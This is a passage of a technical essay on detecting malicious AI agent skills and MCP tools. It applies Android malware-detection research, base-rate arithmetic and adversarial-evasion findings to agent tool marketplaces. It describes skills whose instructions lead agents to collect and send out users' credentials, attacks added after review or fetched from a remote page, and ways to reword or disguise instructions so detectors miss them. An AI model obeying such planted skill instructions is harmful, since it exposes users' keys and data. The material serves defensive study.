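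Their study shows a risk in scoring tools by counting suspicious features. YARA, a general rule-based file scanner, produced an average of 106 alerts on the benign test skills and 60 on the malicious ones. A Microsoft tool that searches for backdoors also produced more alerts on benign skills, 11.7 against 6.3. Size may be part of the reason, as with the popular MCP servers. Drebin's learned weights avoid some of this problem because common, harmless features can get little or no weight.

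### Evidence about code and evidence about words

The table lists the main tests. Their detection and false-positive rates are not directly comparable, because each row except the two from MaliciousSkillBench uses different skills or tools.

| Detector | Source of malicious items | Malicious / benign | Features | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier by Mattsson and colleagues | One benchmark of artificial attacks | 48 / 94 | Words in tool descriptions | 100% | 0% |
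| Linear SVM by Wang and colleagues | Held-back collections, mostly artificial attacks | 839 / 545 | Words in skill instructions | 96% | 62% |
| SkillsMetric, single run | Artificial attacks, mostly in real skills | 266 / 2,000 | Commands, data flows, libraries, declarations, encoded text | 62% | 5% |
| SkillFortify, own test | Generated skills | 270 / 270 | Dangerous patterns, inferred and declared capabilities | 93% | 0% |
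| SkillFortify in MaliciousSkillBench | Held-back collections, mostly artificial attacks | 839 / 545 | The same, from instruction text only | 25% | 50% |
| Locate-and-Judge, laboratory | Attacks inserted into real skills | 21 / 120 | Passages that draw a model's attention | 52% | 0% |
| Full system by Truong-Le and colleagues | Public collections, with real and generated attacks | 80 / 60 | Instructions, code patterns, sandbox records | 85% | 8% |

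The results for the two linear classifiers and Locate-and-Judge show that wording can be a strong signal within one collection, and that a classifier may mistake a new writing style for an attack. Because these results are about text, they don't show whether Drebin's permission and API features would work for agent tools.

SkillsMetric and SkillFortify bear more directly on that question because they look for commands, network access, file operations and undeclared capabilities. The static stage of the combined system also provides some evidence, although many of its rules search for suspicious text of any kind. None of these studies reports how well sensitive API calls or permissions would work without the other features. The most encouraging result is SkillsMetric's 93% detection rate for attacks that send data out, which supports tracing data from a sensitive source to the network. Declarations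 have much weaker support, since SkillsMetric gives them little weight and SkillFortify caught nothing through them that its pattern list had missed.

A broader comparison suggests that the meaning of a skill's access matters more than a list of its calls. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six detectors on seven sets of skills. Detectors that used a language model were generally more accurate and more consistent across sets than those that used only rules. The best one, skill-vetter, is itself a skill that guides a coding agent through a security review, which includes checking whether a skill's requested permissions fit its purpose. With one model, it missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of benign ones.

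Permissions may therefore be useful as evidence for a reviewer that takes a skill's purpose into account, even if they make a poor classifier on their own. However, such a reviewer can be unstable, unlike a Drebin-style sum, which would always give the same skill the same score. When Yang and colleagues changed the language model behind another detector, its F1 on one set of real malicious skills rose from 0.16 to 0.79.

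### No test on later tools

No published study appears to have trained a Drebin-style model on the permissions and API calls of real malicious tools and tested it on tools published later. Mattsson and colleagues trained on text and split their data at random. Wang and colleagues held out whole sources, which is a demanding test, but they also trained on text. SkillsMetric and SkillFortify analyze code, but people set their weights and rules.

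Tests of recent detectors still don't show how well they would perform on future attacks. *LatentTriad* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model's internal activity and tests it on 5,830 skills, keeping related skills on the same side of the train-test split. *SkillScreen* (2026) describes a detector that scores a skill's instructions and tests it with random splits, splits by structure and splits by source. These designs can reveal whether a detector depends on near-copies or on a particular collection.

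Real malicious skills are also hard to collect retrospectively. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports 627 confirmed malicious skills in a copy of ClawHub from April 20, 2026, but only 23 of them were still identifiable in the public registry by July 15. Wang and colleagues had to get 236 malicious skills from other researchers' saved copies because the public datasets contained only labels and descriptions.

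The 627 skills would outnumber the 413 malicious apps in Drebin's first test over time, but most of the skills came from a few publishers. If one publisher uploads variants of the same attack for several weeks, a split by date could put earlier variants in the training data and later ones in the test data. Exact copies cause the same problem, and Yang and colleagues found that removing duplicates reduced one set of 703 real malicious skills to 193. A fair test would therefore have to report results separately for publishers and attacks that the detector had never seen. For such a test, someone would also have to save new skills and their publication dates before a marketplace removes the malicious ones.

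## How many alarms would be false?

If a detector with Drebin's published accuracy scanned a marketplace where one skill in 600 is malicious, about seven of every eight alarms would be false. On Drebin's own collection of apps, about one in five would be false. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of items that are malicious. For agent tools, estimates of that rate vary more than thirtyfold, partly because researchers don't agree on what to count.

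### Precision from Bayes' rule

Suppose a detector examines N items. Let b be the base rate, R the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Of the N·b malicious items, the detector flags R·N·b. Of the N·(1 − b) benign items, it flags f·N·(1 − b). Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, P, and N cancels out:

P = R·b / (R·b + f·(1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule. It converts the probability that a malicious item raises an alarm into the probability that an alarm comes from a malicious item. Dividing true alarms by false ones gives a version that is easier to use:

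true alarms / false alarms = (R / f) · (b / (1 − b))

The ratio R / f describes the detector, and b / (1 − b) describes the collection. Drebin detected 94% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, so its R / f is 94. It produces more true alarms than false ones only if more than one item in 95 is malicious.

The table applies Drebin's two rates to its own apps and to two collections of skills:

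| Collection | Malicious | Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129,013 apps in Drebin's evaluation | 5,560 | 4.3% | 5,226 | 1,235 | 81% |
| 98,380 skills, confirmed cases | 157 | 0.16% | 148 | 982 | 13% |
| 6,309 skills, verdicts from a model | 338 | 5.4% | 318 | 60 | 84% |

The last two rows are hypothetical because they apply Drebin's error rates to skills, which Drebin has never scanned. SkillsMetric's developers did test it on skills, and at a base rate of 0.16%, about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

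The two base rates for skills use different definitions and samples. Liu and colleagues counted a skill only if they saw it misbehave and two people judged it malicious. Pandey and colleagues got 5.4% by counting every skill that their language model rated as suspicious or malicious, in a sample that left out the most and least popular skills. Both studies took skills from skillsmp.com, where Liu and colleagues' confirmed rate was 0.19% and the rate from Pandey and colleagues' model was 6.6%. The different definitions probably explain more of this difference than the roughly six months between the studies.

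A stricter threshold greatly improves precision when malicious items are rare. Arp's later version of Drebin detected 79% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At a base rate of 0.16%, those rates would raise precision from 13% to 56%, but the detector would miss about 24 more of the 157 malicious skills. To reach 90% precision while detecting 94% of malicious skills, it could wrongly flag only about one benign skill in 6,000.

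### From 98,380 skills to 157

The 0.16% comes from Liu and colleagues' search, which narrowed the collection by pattern matching, a sandbox and manual review:

| Stage | Skills remaining | Share later confirmed as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from two sites | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Showed a run-time indicator | 762 | 21% |
| Confirmed by both reviewers | 157 | |

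The researchers ran each skill in the sandbox three to five times with different inputs, starting it through its documented entry points and with requests that a language model had written from the skill's description. They counted four behaviours as run-time indicators: sending the fake keys to an outside address, contacting undocumented domains, decoding hidden code, and unexpectedly using administrator rights.

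The two reviewers worked independently and confirmed a skill only if both considered it at least probably malicious. They agreed on 94.5% of the 762 skills. Most of the 605 they rejected were legitimate security tools, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences. The sites later removed all 157 confirmed skills.

The stages help because each one raises the base rate for the next, as the last column shows. If the researchers had sent all 98,380 skills straight to manual review, they would have read more than 600 for each malicious one. After the pattern search and the sandbox, they read about five for each malicious one.

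### Is 157 too low?

At least 157 skills were malicious, but it is hard to say how much higher the true number is. Liu and colleagues sampled 413 of the 4,130 skills that had matched a pattern but that they had not confirmed as malicious. They judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers, meaning code that waits for a condition their 60-second test did not create. Another 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks the pipeline had missed.

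If every skill with a dormant trigger is malicious, the collection contains about 4,100 malicious skills instead of 157. The base rate would be 4.2%, and a detector with Drebin's error rates would have a precision of about 80%.

That reading is hard to accept because a share of 4.9% implies about 200 legitimate security tools among the 4,130 skills, yet the manual review alone found more than 300 harmless tools among the 605 it rejected. The patterns also match a lot of ordinary code. The researchers point out that a skill that reads an environment variable may be stealing a key or just loading its settings. The true number is probably above 157, but the sample is weak evidence that it is close to 4,100.

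One publisher supplied 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54%), all from a single template that imitated different brands. Once a site removes that publisher's skills, the remaining 72 malicious skills make up 0.07% of the collection, and the same hypothetical detector's precision falls to about 6%.

### Static scanners on their own

Liu and colleagues compared their pipeline with Skill Scanner, a static tool from Cisco. They estimated Skill Scanner's precision at 1.1% at most, even assuming it caught all 157 malicious skills. That implies more than 14,000 alarms.

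Many of the false alarms occurred because the scanner matched text without checking its context. It reported re.compile(), a routine Python function for preparing a text search, as code injection because its rule matched any call named compile(). It reported sample commands in documentation and made-up keys in test files as leaked credentials, and the usual command for clearing a software installer's cache as a destructive operation.

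Even a scanner that catches every malicious item can't raise more true alarms than there are malicious items, so its precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of items it flags. SkillsMetric flagged 1.75% of public skills. If 0.16% of all public skills were malicious, its precision was at most about 9%.

Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their own pipeline and call this a 90-fold improvement. The comparison isn't fair, because they measured the 99.6% on 150 malicious and 150 benign skills. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.16%, precision would be about 28%. The test skills were also easy for the pipeline, because the malicious half came from the 157 skills it had already confirmed and the benign half came from skills that matched none of its patterns. The best reason to trust the 157 is that two people examined each of them.

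### Three scanners on ClawHub

Scanners also disagree about which skills to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills, using the latest version of each as of May 31, 2026. One scanner was VirusTotal. The second was a static analyser that looks for risky code and text. The third, SkillSpector, uses rules and a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. Several of the researchers work for Nvidia, which makes SkillSpector, and others work for the OpenClaw Foundation.

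At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, or 53%. Of those, 82% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 were flagged by all three.

ClawHub also gives each skill a final verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. It called 206 skills (0.3%) malicious and 25,504 (38%) suspicious. The table treats these verdicts as correct and works out each scanner's precision, first counting only malicious skills as hits and then counting suspicious ones too:

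| Scanner | Share of skills flagged | Precision, malicious only | Precision, malicious or suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 2.9% | 65% |
| Static analyser | 6.6% | 0.6% | 69% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 0.04% | 59% |

VirusTotal's precision is 2.9% or 65%, depending only on whether a "suspicious" verdict counts as an alarm. SkillSpector flagged 14 of the 206 malicious skills, and a skill it flagged was less likely than average to have a malicious verdict. That doesn't make it a bad scanner, because Koc and colleagues describe its findings as advice about how much damage a skill could do. For example, it gave the maximum risk score to a harmless skill that copies meeting notes using the owner's login.

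However, the verdicts are a weak standard for judging the scanners. A language model produces them after seeing the scanners' results, so they partly depend on the results they are used to check. "Malicious" also covers breaches of marketplace policy. One skill got that verdict for openly promoting ways around CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out automated programs.

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, compared ClawHub's scanners with human judgement instead. Two people with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanner results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that called for human review, which is a broader test than malice. Here the third scanner is one based on a language model:

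| Scanner | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Static analyser | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

One scanner wrongly flags 19% of acceptable skills but still has a precision of 67%, because so many of the skills tested were unacceptable. By Bayes' rule, all three rows imply a base rate of about 39%. If the scanners had the same error rates for malicious skills, at a base rate of 0.16%, all three would have a precision below 1%.

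The 180 skills came from a pool of only 276 whose files the researchers could match exactly to an earlier archive, so the rates may not hold for ClawHub as a whole. The scanners also missed a lot, since the reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills in the pool that no scanner had flagged.

### Checking a skill against its repository

Many skills belong to larger software projects, and the rest of the project can explain why a skill needs a shell or a key. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used that context to re-examine alarms. They collected 238,180 skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, and found the same kind of disagreement between scanners. The share of skills flagged ranged from 17% to 42% across scanners on ClawHub, and from 4% to 27% on another marketplace, Skills.sh. Of the 27,111 Skills.sh skills that five scanners had all examined, 8,402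 were flagged by at least one scanner and 33 by all five.

Even the same scanner can produce very different figures. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills in this collection, but only 7.7% of those in the larger collection from the end of May. The marketplace had grown a lot between the two, and the studies may also have counted results differently.

For the re-examination, Holzbauer and colleagues chose skills that Cisco's scanner had rated as a high or critical risk and that their own language-model analysis had also flagged. They sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and a repository (the online folder that holds a project's files) and could download 2,887. They then used a language model to assess whether the skill suited the project and whether the project itself looked malicious, based on excerpts from the skill, the project's introduction and up to three other files. Only 15 of the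 2,887 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

The 0.52% is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, not of all skills, so it is closer to a precision than to a base rate. If the method is right, more than 99% of even these doubly flagged cases were false alarms.

But there is little evidence that the method is right. Two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and considered all of them benign, which would still be fairly likely if one in ten were malicious. The method also relies on material that an attacker may control. As the researchers acknowledge, someone who publishes a malicious skill can write a project around it that makes the skill look natural. In Liu and colleagues' collection, one attacker had copied a legitimate presentation skill and added three lines that secretly uploaded the user's files, so most of that skill would match an honest project.

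Repository context is therefore better for deciding which alarms to review first than for dismissing them. At about one cent per skill, it is cheap enough to use this way.

### Apps, installations and devices

The base rate also depends on whether we count apps or installations. In a store with 990 benign apps installed 1,000 times each and 10 malicious apps installed 10 times each, one app in a hundred is malicious, but only about one installation in 10,000 is. The first rate applies to a detector that scans the store's catalogue, and the second to one that checks each app as a user installs it.

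In 2025, Google's scanner identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. Google also blocked 266 million risky installation attempts that year, involving 872,000 different apps, or about 305 attempts per app. None of these numbers is a rate, because Google doesn't compare them with the number of harmless apps or installations.

Google (2025) reported over 50 times more malware from sources on the open internet than on Google Play. By March 2026 the figure was over 90 times, according to *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026). These multiples could refer to apps, installations or something else. Both appeared in announcements of a rule that developers must verify their identity, so Google had a reason to stress the danger outside its store.

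*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2020), an independent study of installations, found a much smaller gap. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of unwanted ones, while alternative app stores accounted for 5.7% of all installations and 10.4% of unwanted ones. An installation from an alternative store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play, but most unwanted installations still came from Google Play because most installations did. These results don't contradict Google's figures, because "unwanted" is a broader category than malware and alternative stores are probably safer than files from random websites.

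Google has long measured by a third unit, the device. Its *Android ecosystem security* charts the share of devices that have at least one harmful app from Google Play. In 2017, 0.09% of devices that used only Google Play had a harmful app, compared with about 0.82% of devices that also installed apps from elsewhere (Google, 2018).

With 41 apps on a phone, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 0.41 false alarms on average. If 0.09% of phones have one harmful app each and the detector catches 94% of those apps, it produces about 0.0008 true alarms per phone. That is nearly 500 false alarms for every true one, or about 50 for phones that also install apps from other sources. These ratios are only rough estimates because the calculation combines an American app count from 2012 with worldwide device rates from 2017.

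### From 41 apps to 10,000 tool calls

Arp and colleagues accepted a 1% false-positive rate because a phone held only about 41 apps. At that rate, about a third of owners would see at least one false alarm. They would deal with it once, then see few new alarms until they installed another app.

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and a detector checks each one. A false-positive rate of 1% then means about 100 false alarms a day. If only one of the day's calls is harmful, fewer than 1% of the alarms will be true. If the agent stops at every alarm, false alarms will interrupt about 40% of tasks that need 50 calls, assuming that errors on different calls are independent.

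The detector's accuracy hasn't changed, but it now makes a decision for every call instead of every app. If it checked each tool only once, at installation, an agent with 41 tools would produce 0.41 false alarms on average, just as the phone did. But it then couldn't flag an approved tool that later does something harmful.

In practice, errors on different calls are probably related. If the detector tends to flag one harmless tool, that tool might cause most of the 100 alarms, and the user could silence them by approving it once. But the approval would also silence a true alarm about the same tool.

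To raise only one false alarm a day, the detector would need a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher would take about 30,000 benign calls, even if none of them raised a false alarm. SkillsMetric's test had 2,000 benign skills, the largest benign set among the detectors compared in the previous section.

A marketplace can tolerate more false alarms than an agent's user can. ClawHub grew fastest in March 2026, and Xiong and Zhang counted 26,229 skills from that month that were still listed in June, or about 850 a day. With Drebin's error rates and a base rate of 0.16%, a detector would flag about ten of them each day, about one of which would be malicious. A small team could review ten skills a day, so a precision of 13% would be acceptable there, as long as the marketplace didn't block skills automatically. A scanner that flags 49% of skills,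 as SkillSpector does, would give the same team more than 400 a day to review.

### Over-privilege: true alarms that don't help

Over-privilege has a high base rate, so most alarms can be true and still be of little use. For example, Stowaway flagged more than a third of all Android apps, and nearly all of its alarms were correct in a manual check. But a reviewer who can examine only one app in a hundred needs to know which flagged apps to open first.

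Agent skills have an extreme form of this problem. Xiong and Zhang searched 64,324 skills for signs of 12 kinds of access, such as running shell commands, using the network or reading credentials, and found at least one kind in 85% of them. Their rules are broad, since a web address in the text can count as network access, and access isn't necessarily excessive. But a marketplace that treated any such sign as a warning would flag about 54,700 skills without ranking them.

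Bayes' rule shows how little such a warning can reveal. A flag multiplies the probability that a skill is malicious by the detection rate divided by the share of skills flagged. The detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the multiplier can't exceed one divided by the share flagged:

| Sign of access | Share of skills | Largest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 12 kinds | 85% | 1.2 |
| Shell commands | 58% | 1.7 |
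| Four or more kinds | 25% | 4 |
| Destructive actions, such as deleting files | 1.6% | 62 |

An alarm with Drebin's error rates would raise the probability that a skill is malicious from 0.16% to 13%. A flag for any kind of access could raise it to only 0.19%, even if every malicious skill had the flag.

A rare flag can be more informative than a common one, but it may not be. If few malicious skills delete anything, the multiplier for destructive actions would be far below 62. Pairs of capabilities are a reasonable compromise. Pandey and colleagues found credentials and network access together in 6% of skills, which allows a multiplier of up to 16. Many attacks that steal keys also need both. A marketplace could show users everything a skill can access when they install it, and use such pairs to decide which skills its reviewers read first.

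## How do attackers hide from static features?

An attacker can get past a static detector by hiding suspicious features or adding harmless ones. Researchers have made Drebin-style classifiers harder to fool, but a skilled attacker can still evade most of them. Agent tools are easier to disguise than Android apps because much of a tool's behavior can depend on ordinary English. A developer can also change a tool after a detector has approved it.

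### Hiding features on Android

Malware can encrypt its code or text and decrypt it only while running. It can call functions through reflection, so that their names appear only at run time. It can also leave the harmful code out of the package and download it later. Each method removes features from the files that Drebin inspects, so the score no longer includes their weights.

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) tested Drebin on about 1,500 malicious apps, each disguised in seven ways with DexGuard, a commercial product that makes legitimate apps harder to copy or study. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Drebin detected at least 90% of the apps under every disguise. Encrypting the code lowered detection the most, but it left the manifest almost intact because Android has to read the manifest to run the app. Malware that sends text messages must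 therefore still request permission to do so, even if it hides the code that sends them.

That result probably makes Drebin look better than it is. Some of the same malware was in the collection that supplied the training data. DexGuard's makers didn't design it to fool malware detectors, and it left part of the code readable. Demontis and colleagues accept that thorough encryption, or code loaded later, can defeat static analysis completely.

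Drebin treats signs of hiding as features. Arp and colleagues included calls that decrypt data or load extra code, such as Cipher.getInstance() and loadClass(). Drebin can't analyse the hidden code, but it can record that an app probably has some. These calls add to an app's score but don't trigger an alarm by themselves, because legitimate apps use them too. A banking app, for example, has good reasons to encrypt data. An app that decrypts something and also sends texts to premium numbers will score higher than one that only decrypts. Demontis and colleagues suggest also using these signs to decide which apps need to go to a sandbox.

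Drebin records only whether a feature is present, so reordering an app's code or padding it with junk leaves the score unchanged. Renaming the app's components can help it evade detection, however, and component names and network addresses make up most of Drebin's features.

### Adding harmless features

Drebin's negative weights give attackers another option. If a feature makes an app look benign, adding it to malware lowers the score.

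Attackers usually find it easier to add features than to remove them. As Arp explains, an app works just as well with a permission it never uses or code that never runs. But removing a permission or a sensitive call may break the attack. A defender can ignore code that the app can never reach, but this requires a deeper analysis than Drebin's quick scan. The attacker then has to add code that does run, which is more likely to interfere with the malware.

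### How many changes does it take?

For a linear classifier, we can calculate the smallest number of changes that will get a malicious app past the detector. Suppose the app's score is f(x) and the threshold is t. The attacker has to lower the score by the distance

d = f(x) − t.

Removing a feature with a weight of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.5, and so does adding a feature with a weight of −0.5. List every change the attacker could make, starting with the one that lowers the score most, and call the reductions r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. No set of k changes can lower the score by more than the first k reductions on the list. The fewest changes that will work is therefore the smallest k for which

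r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ ≥ d.

If no weight exceeds M in absolute value, k changes can lower the score by at most k · M, so the attacker needs at least d / M changes to lower it by d.

Suppose an app scores 2.0 above the threshold. If the attacker can find enough changes that each lower the score by 0.5, four are enough. If the classifier caps every weight at 0.1, the attacker needs at least 20 changes.

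Making all the weights smaller does not help by itself. Dividing every weight and the threshold by five would reduce the largest weight from 0.5 to 0.1, but the score's distance from the threshold would also shrink, from 2.0 to 0.4, so four changes would still be enough to evade detection. A cap helps only if the score depends on many features. For instance, with a threshold of zero and a cap of 0.1, an app needs at least 20 suspicious features to score 2.0.

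### A classifier with capped weights

Demontis and colleagues built this idea into Drebin's training. Their classifier, Sec-SVM, minimises the same expression as the ordinary SVM but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper limit. Sec-SVM therefore cannot rely on a few very strong features and spreads the weight over many weaker ones.

Sec-SVM was tested against an attacker who knows every weight and makes the most effective changes first. This attacker could add any feature and remove features from the code, but could not remove anything from the manifest. The ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's took 15 changes to fall that far.

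Arp, who also worked on that study, later reported a similar experiment. It included a third classifier that averages 50 SVMs, each trained on a different random part of the data:

| Classifier | Largest weight | Changes made | Detection rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 2.5 | 2 | 63% |
| Average of 50 SVMs | 1 | 5 | 62% |
| Sec-SVM | 0.5 | 20 | 62% |

Without an attack, all three classifiers detected between 94% and 96% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, with Sec-SVM slightly behind the others. Sec-SVM also needs more storage because it uses so many features. Arp found the opposite trade-off with L1 regularisation, which produces a small model that suits a phone but is easier to evade. A single change lowered its detection rate by 16%, twice as much as with the squared penalty.

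Capped weights probably also make Drebin's explanations less useful. If thousands of features have nearly the same weight, the top five account for very little of the score.

The cap also can't protect against an attacker who makes enough changes. Demontis and colleagues found that heavily altered malware can have almost the same features as benign apps. No learning method can separate two groups with the same features, so the defender then needs different features.

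### Altered apps that still work

These experiments changed the list of features and did not build the altered apps. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) argues that a realistic attack must meet four conditions. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. The altered app must still do its harm and must look genuine to someone who inspects it. The changes must also survive simple cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

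They then showed that an attacker can meet these conditions. Their program copied pieces of code from benign apps into malware, where the added code never ran. They collected about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 and trained an ordinary SVM and Sec-SVM on a random two-thirds of them. From the remaining third, they altered only malware that the classifier had caught. Every altered app evaded the classifier that had caught the original, not counting apps for which the copying software crashed. Altering an app usually took less than two minutes. The researchers checked only that the altered apps installed and started.

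The attacker had to change more features to evade Sec-SVM, but this took little extra effort. One piece of copied code can add many features, so changing 20 features doesn't necessarily take 20 times the work of changing one. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting feature changes overstates how secure a classifier is.

Their figures also suggest that capping weights can reduce detection more than the earlier tests implied. Before any attack, the ordinary SVM detected 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (90%), while Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). The two may have had different false-positive rates, so this isn't an exact comparison.

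A classifier with no negative weights could block this kind of attack, because adding features could only raise the score. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a test of this on Windows malware, where it lowered the detection rate by 13% on average and caused many false alarms. Drebin would likely have the same problem, since many of its false alarms are benign apps with too few features to offset the suspicious ones. An attacker could also start with a benign app and add only a small amount of malicious code.

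### Robust detection in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 competition tested Android detectors against attackers who could change up to 100 features per app. Entrants had to keep their false-positive rate at or below 1%. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the winner, which passes each app through a sequence of differently trained neural networks until one of them reaches a decision. An attacker who fools the first network may have to start again with the next.

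DeepTrust's detection rate under attack was up to 266% higher than the next-best entry's, or 3.66 times as high. Detection rates can't exceed 100%, so the next-best entry caught at most 27% of the altered malware in the test with that margin. The other entries included Drebin and Sec-SVM. Sec-SVM looked strong in 2017 but did poorly against 100 changes.

Attackers don't need to know a detector's weights either. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose which changes to make to malware. They trained it against a stand-in detector, then gave it up to 20 attempts per app against the real one, which returned only a verdict of benign or malicious. Across seven detectors, an average of 78.8% of the malware evaded detection.

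When the stand-in was the same type of model as the target, randomly chosen changes fooled the ordinary SVM in 74% of cases and Sec-SVM, which caps its weights, in 54%. The trained program fooled the ordinary SVM in 99% of cases and Sec-SVM in 98%. The cap therefore helped against random changes but hardly at all against the trained program.

These success rates may be too high in practice, because McFadden and colleagues calculated how each change would affect the features and did not build every altered app. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) found that many earlier attacks broke the apps they altered. Its own attacks, which kept the apps working, still evaded four detectors and roughly halved detections by commercial scanners.

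The most successful defence that McFadden and colleagues tested was adversarial training. The defender attacks the detector, adds the malware it missed to the training data, retrains it, and repeats. After 15 rounds, attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the detector. But the protection weakened when attackers could make kinds of changes that the training had not included.

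Ordinary retraining can also undo some of this protection. When the researchers updated a hardened detector with newly labelled apps, it became better at detecting current malware but easier to evade. Including simulated attacks in each update preserved both its detection of current malware and its resistance to evasion. An operator who retrains a detector every month to keep it current should therefore also test it against altered malware each time.

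### Disguising an agent skill

The four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set out for Android are mostly easier to meet with an agent skill:

| Condition | Android app | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | Mostly adding code, because removal can break the app | Adding, deleting or rewording almost any text |
| Harm still works | The altered app has to run correctly | The agent has to follow the reworded instruction |
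| Looks genuine | The code has to resemble a real app's | The text has to read like normal documentation |
| Survives cleaning | Defenders can remove code that never runs | Defenders can't easily tell which sentences the agent will ignore |

The second condition can work against the attacker. An app's code always does the same thing in the same circumstances, but an agent's model may ignore or refuse a harmful instruction. An instruction vague enough to get past a detector may also be too vague for the agent to follow.

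Harmful instructions can be written in ordinary words. An instruction for an agent to include a configuration file in a report could be a sensible request or a way to steal passwords, depending on the file and who receives the report. A detector trained on words may catch one version and miss a paraphrase. Capping the weight of each word would prevent any single word from determining the classification, but a language model can reword a whole paragraph in seconds, changing many words at once.

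Attackers don't always need to hide a harmful action's features, because those features can look normal. Agents routinely delete files, upload documents and install software. SkillsMetric missed every test attack that destroyed files or permissions because the commands were so common.

A detector has less evidence to use when a skill hides its code than when an Android app does. Encrypted Android malware still has to request its permissions in the manifest. A skill can use the shell without declaring it, so if its script is encrypted, the encryption itself may be the only evidence left.

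### Tools that change after review

An attacker can also publish a harmless tool, wait until people trust it, and then add malicious code. No detector can catch this by scanning the first version.

This has happened on skills.sh, a public marketplace run by the cloud company Vercel. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that the security company Zenity Labs had found copies of existing skills under similar names. The copies did nothing malicious at first, but after they built up downloads, their publishers added instructions that made agents collect login keys and other credentials and send them away.

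One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations. One person can install a skill many times, so this isn't the number of victims. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity had identified, but anyone who had already installed one still had to delete it by hand.

A skill can also turn harmful without any change to its own files. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which the security firm AIR published a skill that sent agents to an outside web page for content. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. AIR then changed the page. The new content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address. By AIR's own count, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

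The scanners may have judged the skill's files correctly. They could not judge a page that AIR had yet to write.

### Which defences carry over?

Capped weights are worth using for agent tools if the classifier has many features, but they do little for a short list like AgentBound's 18 capabilities, where an attacker would never need more than 18 changes. A classifier with a short list has to rely on features that the attack can't do without. For example, a skill that steals keys over the internet needs access to both the keys and the network. An attacker may hide this access but can't remove it without breaking the attack.

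Evidence should count for little if a publisher can easily add it. A marketplace could refuse to lower a skill's risk score for polished documentation or a long list of harmless functions. Classifiers without negative weights use the same idea. They raise some extra false alarms, and the marketplace's scoring would too.

Retraining also applies to detectors for agent skills, preferably with reworded and disguised attacks in the training data. It is riskier in a small marketplace, where one publisher may supply a large share of the known malicious skills and so influence what the detector learns. In Liu and colleagues' collection, a single publisher accounted for more than half of the malicious skills.

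Flagging opaque content may be even more useful for skills than for apps. Encrypted text, unreadable code and instructions that the agent must fetch from elsewhere all prevent a proper review. A marketplace can ask the author to include this content in readable form, and withhold automatic approval until then, without having to prove that the skill is malicious.

Changes after review need a different defence, such as version pinning, where an agent runs only the exact version that someone approved. The agent's software can enforce this by comparing the files' digital fingerprint with the approved one, since any edit changes the fingerprint. Pinning would have protected people who had approved a harmless version of the skills on skills.sh. It would not have stopped AIR's test, because the skill's files stayed the same. To cover that case, the package has to include the outside content, or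 the software has to check that content's fingerprint too.

Remote MCP servers are harder to pin to one version. A client can store the names and descriptions of a server's tools and ask for a new review if they change. But it can't see the tools' code, which the operator could replace without changing the descriptions.

Pinning also delays useful updates, including security fixes, so somebody has to review new versions promptly. Static features could help, because comparing two versions of a tool is easier than judging a new tool from scratch. If an update to a text formatter adds access to credentials and the network, a marketplace can hold it for review even if neither kind of access is unusual among its tools. Updates that add no sensitive access could go through faster.

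An attacker could get around this check by publishing a skill that needs broad access from the start. A deployment skill that already uses a shell, the network and the owner's keys can become malicious without gaining any new capability. Reviewers of such skills have to read the changed lines in every update.

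## What can be checked only while the agent runs?

A package gets the same verdict for every task, but whether an agent should use a tool depends on what the user wants done. An agent needs an email tool that can send messages when replying to a customer, but not when counting today's unread mail. Inspecting the tool can't distinguish these cases because the tool is the same in both. A sandbox test before release isn't enough either, because it covers only the tasks the testers chose. This is one reason static analysis and sandbox execution flagged such different skills.

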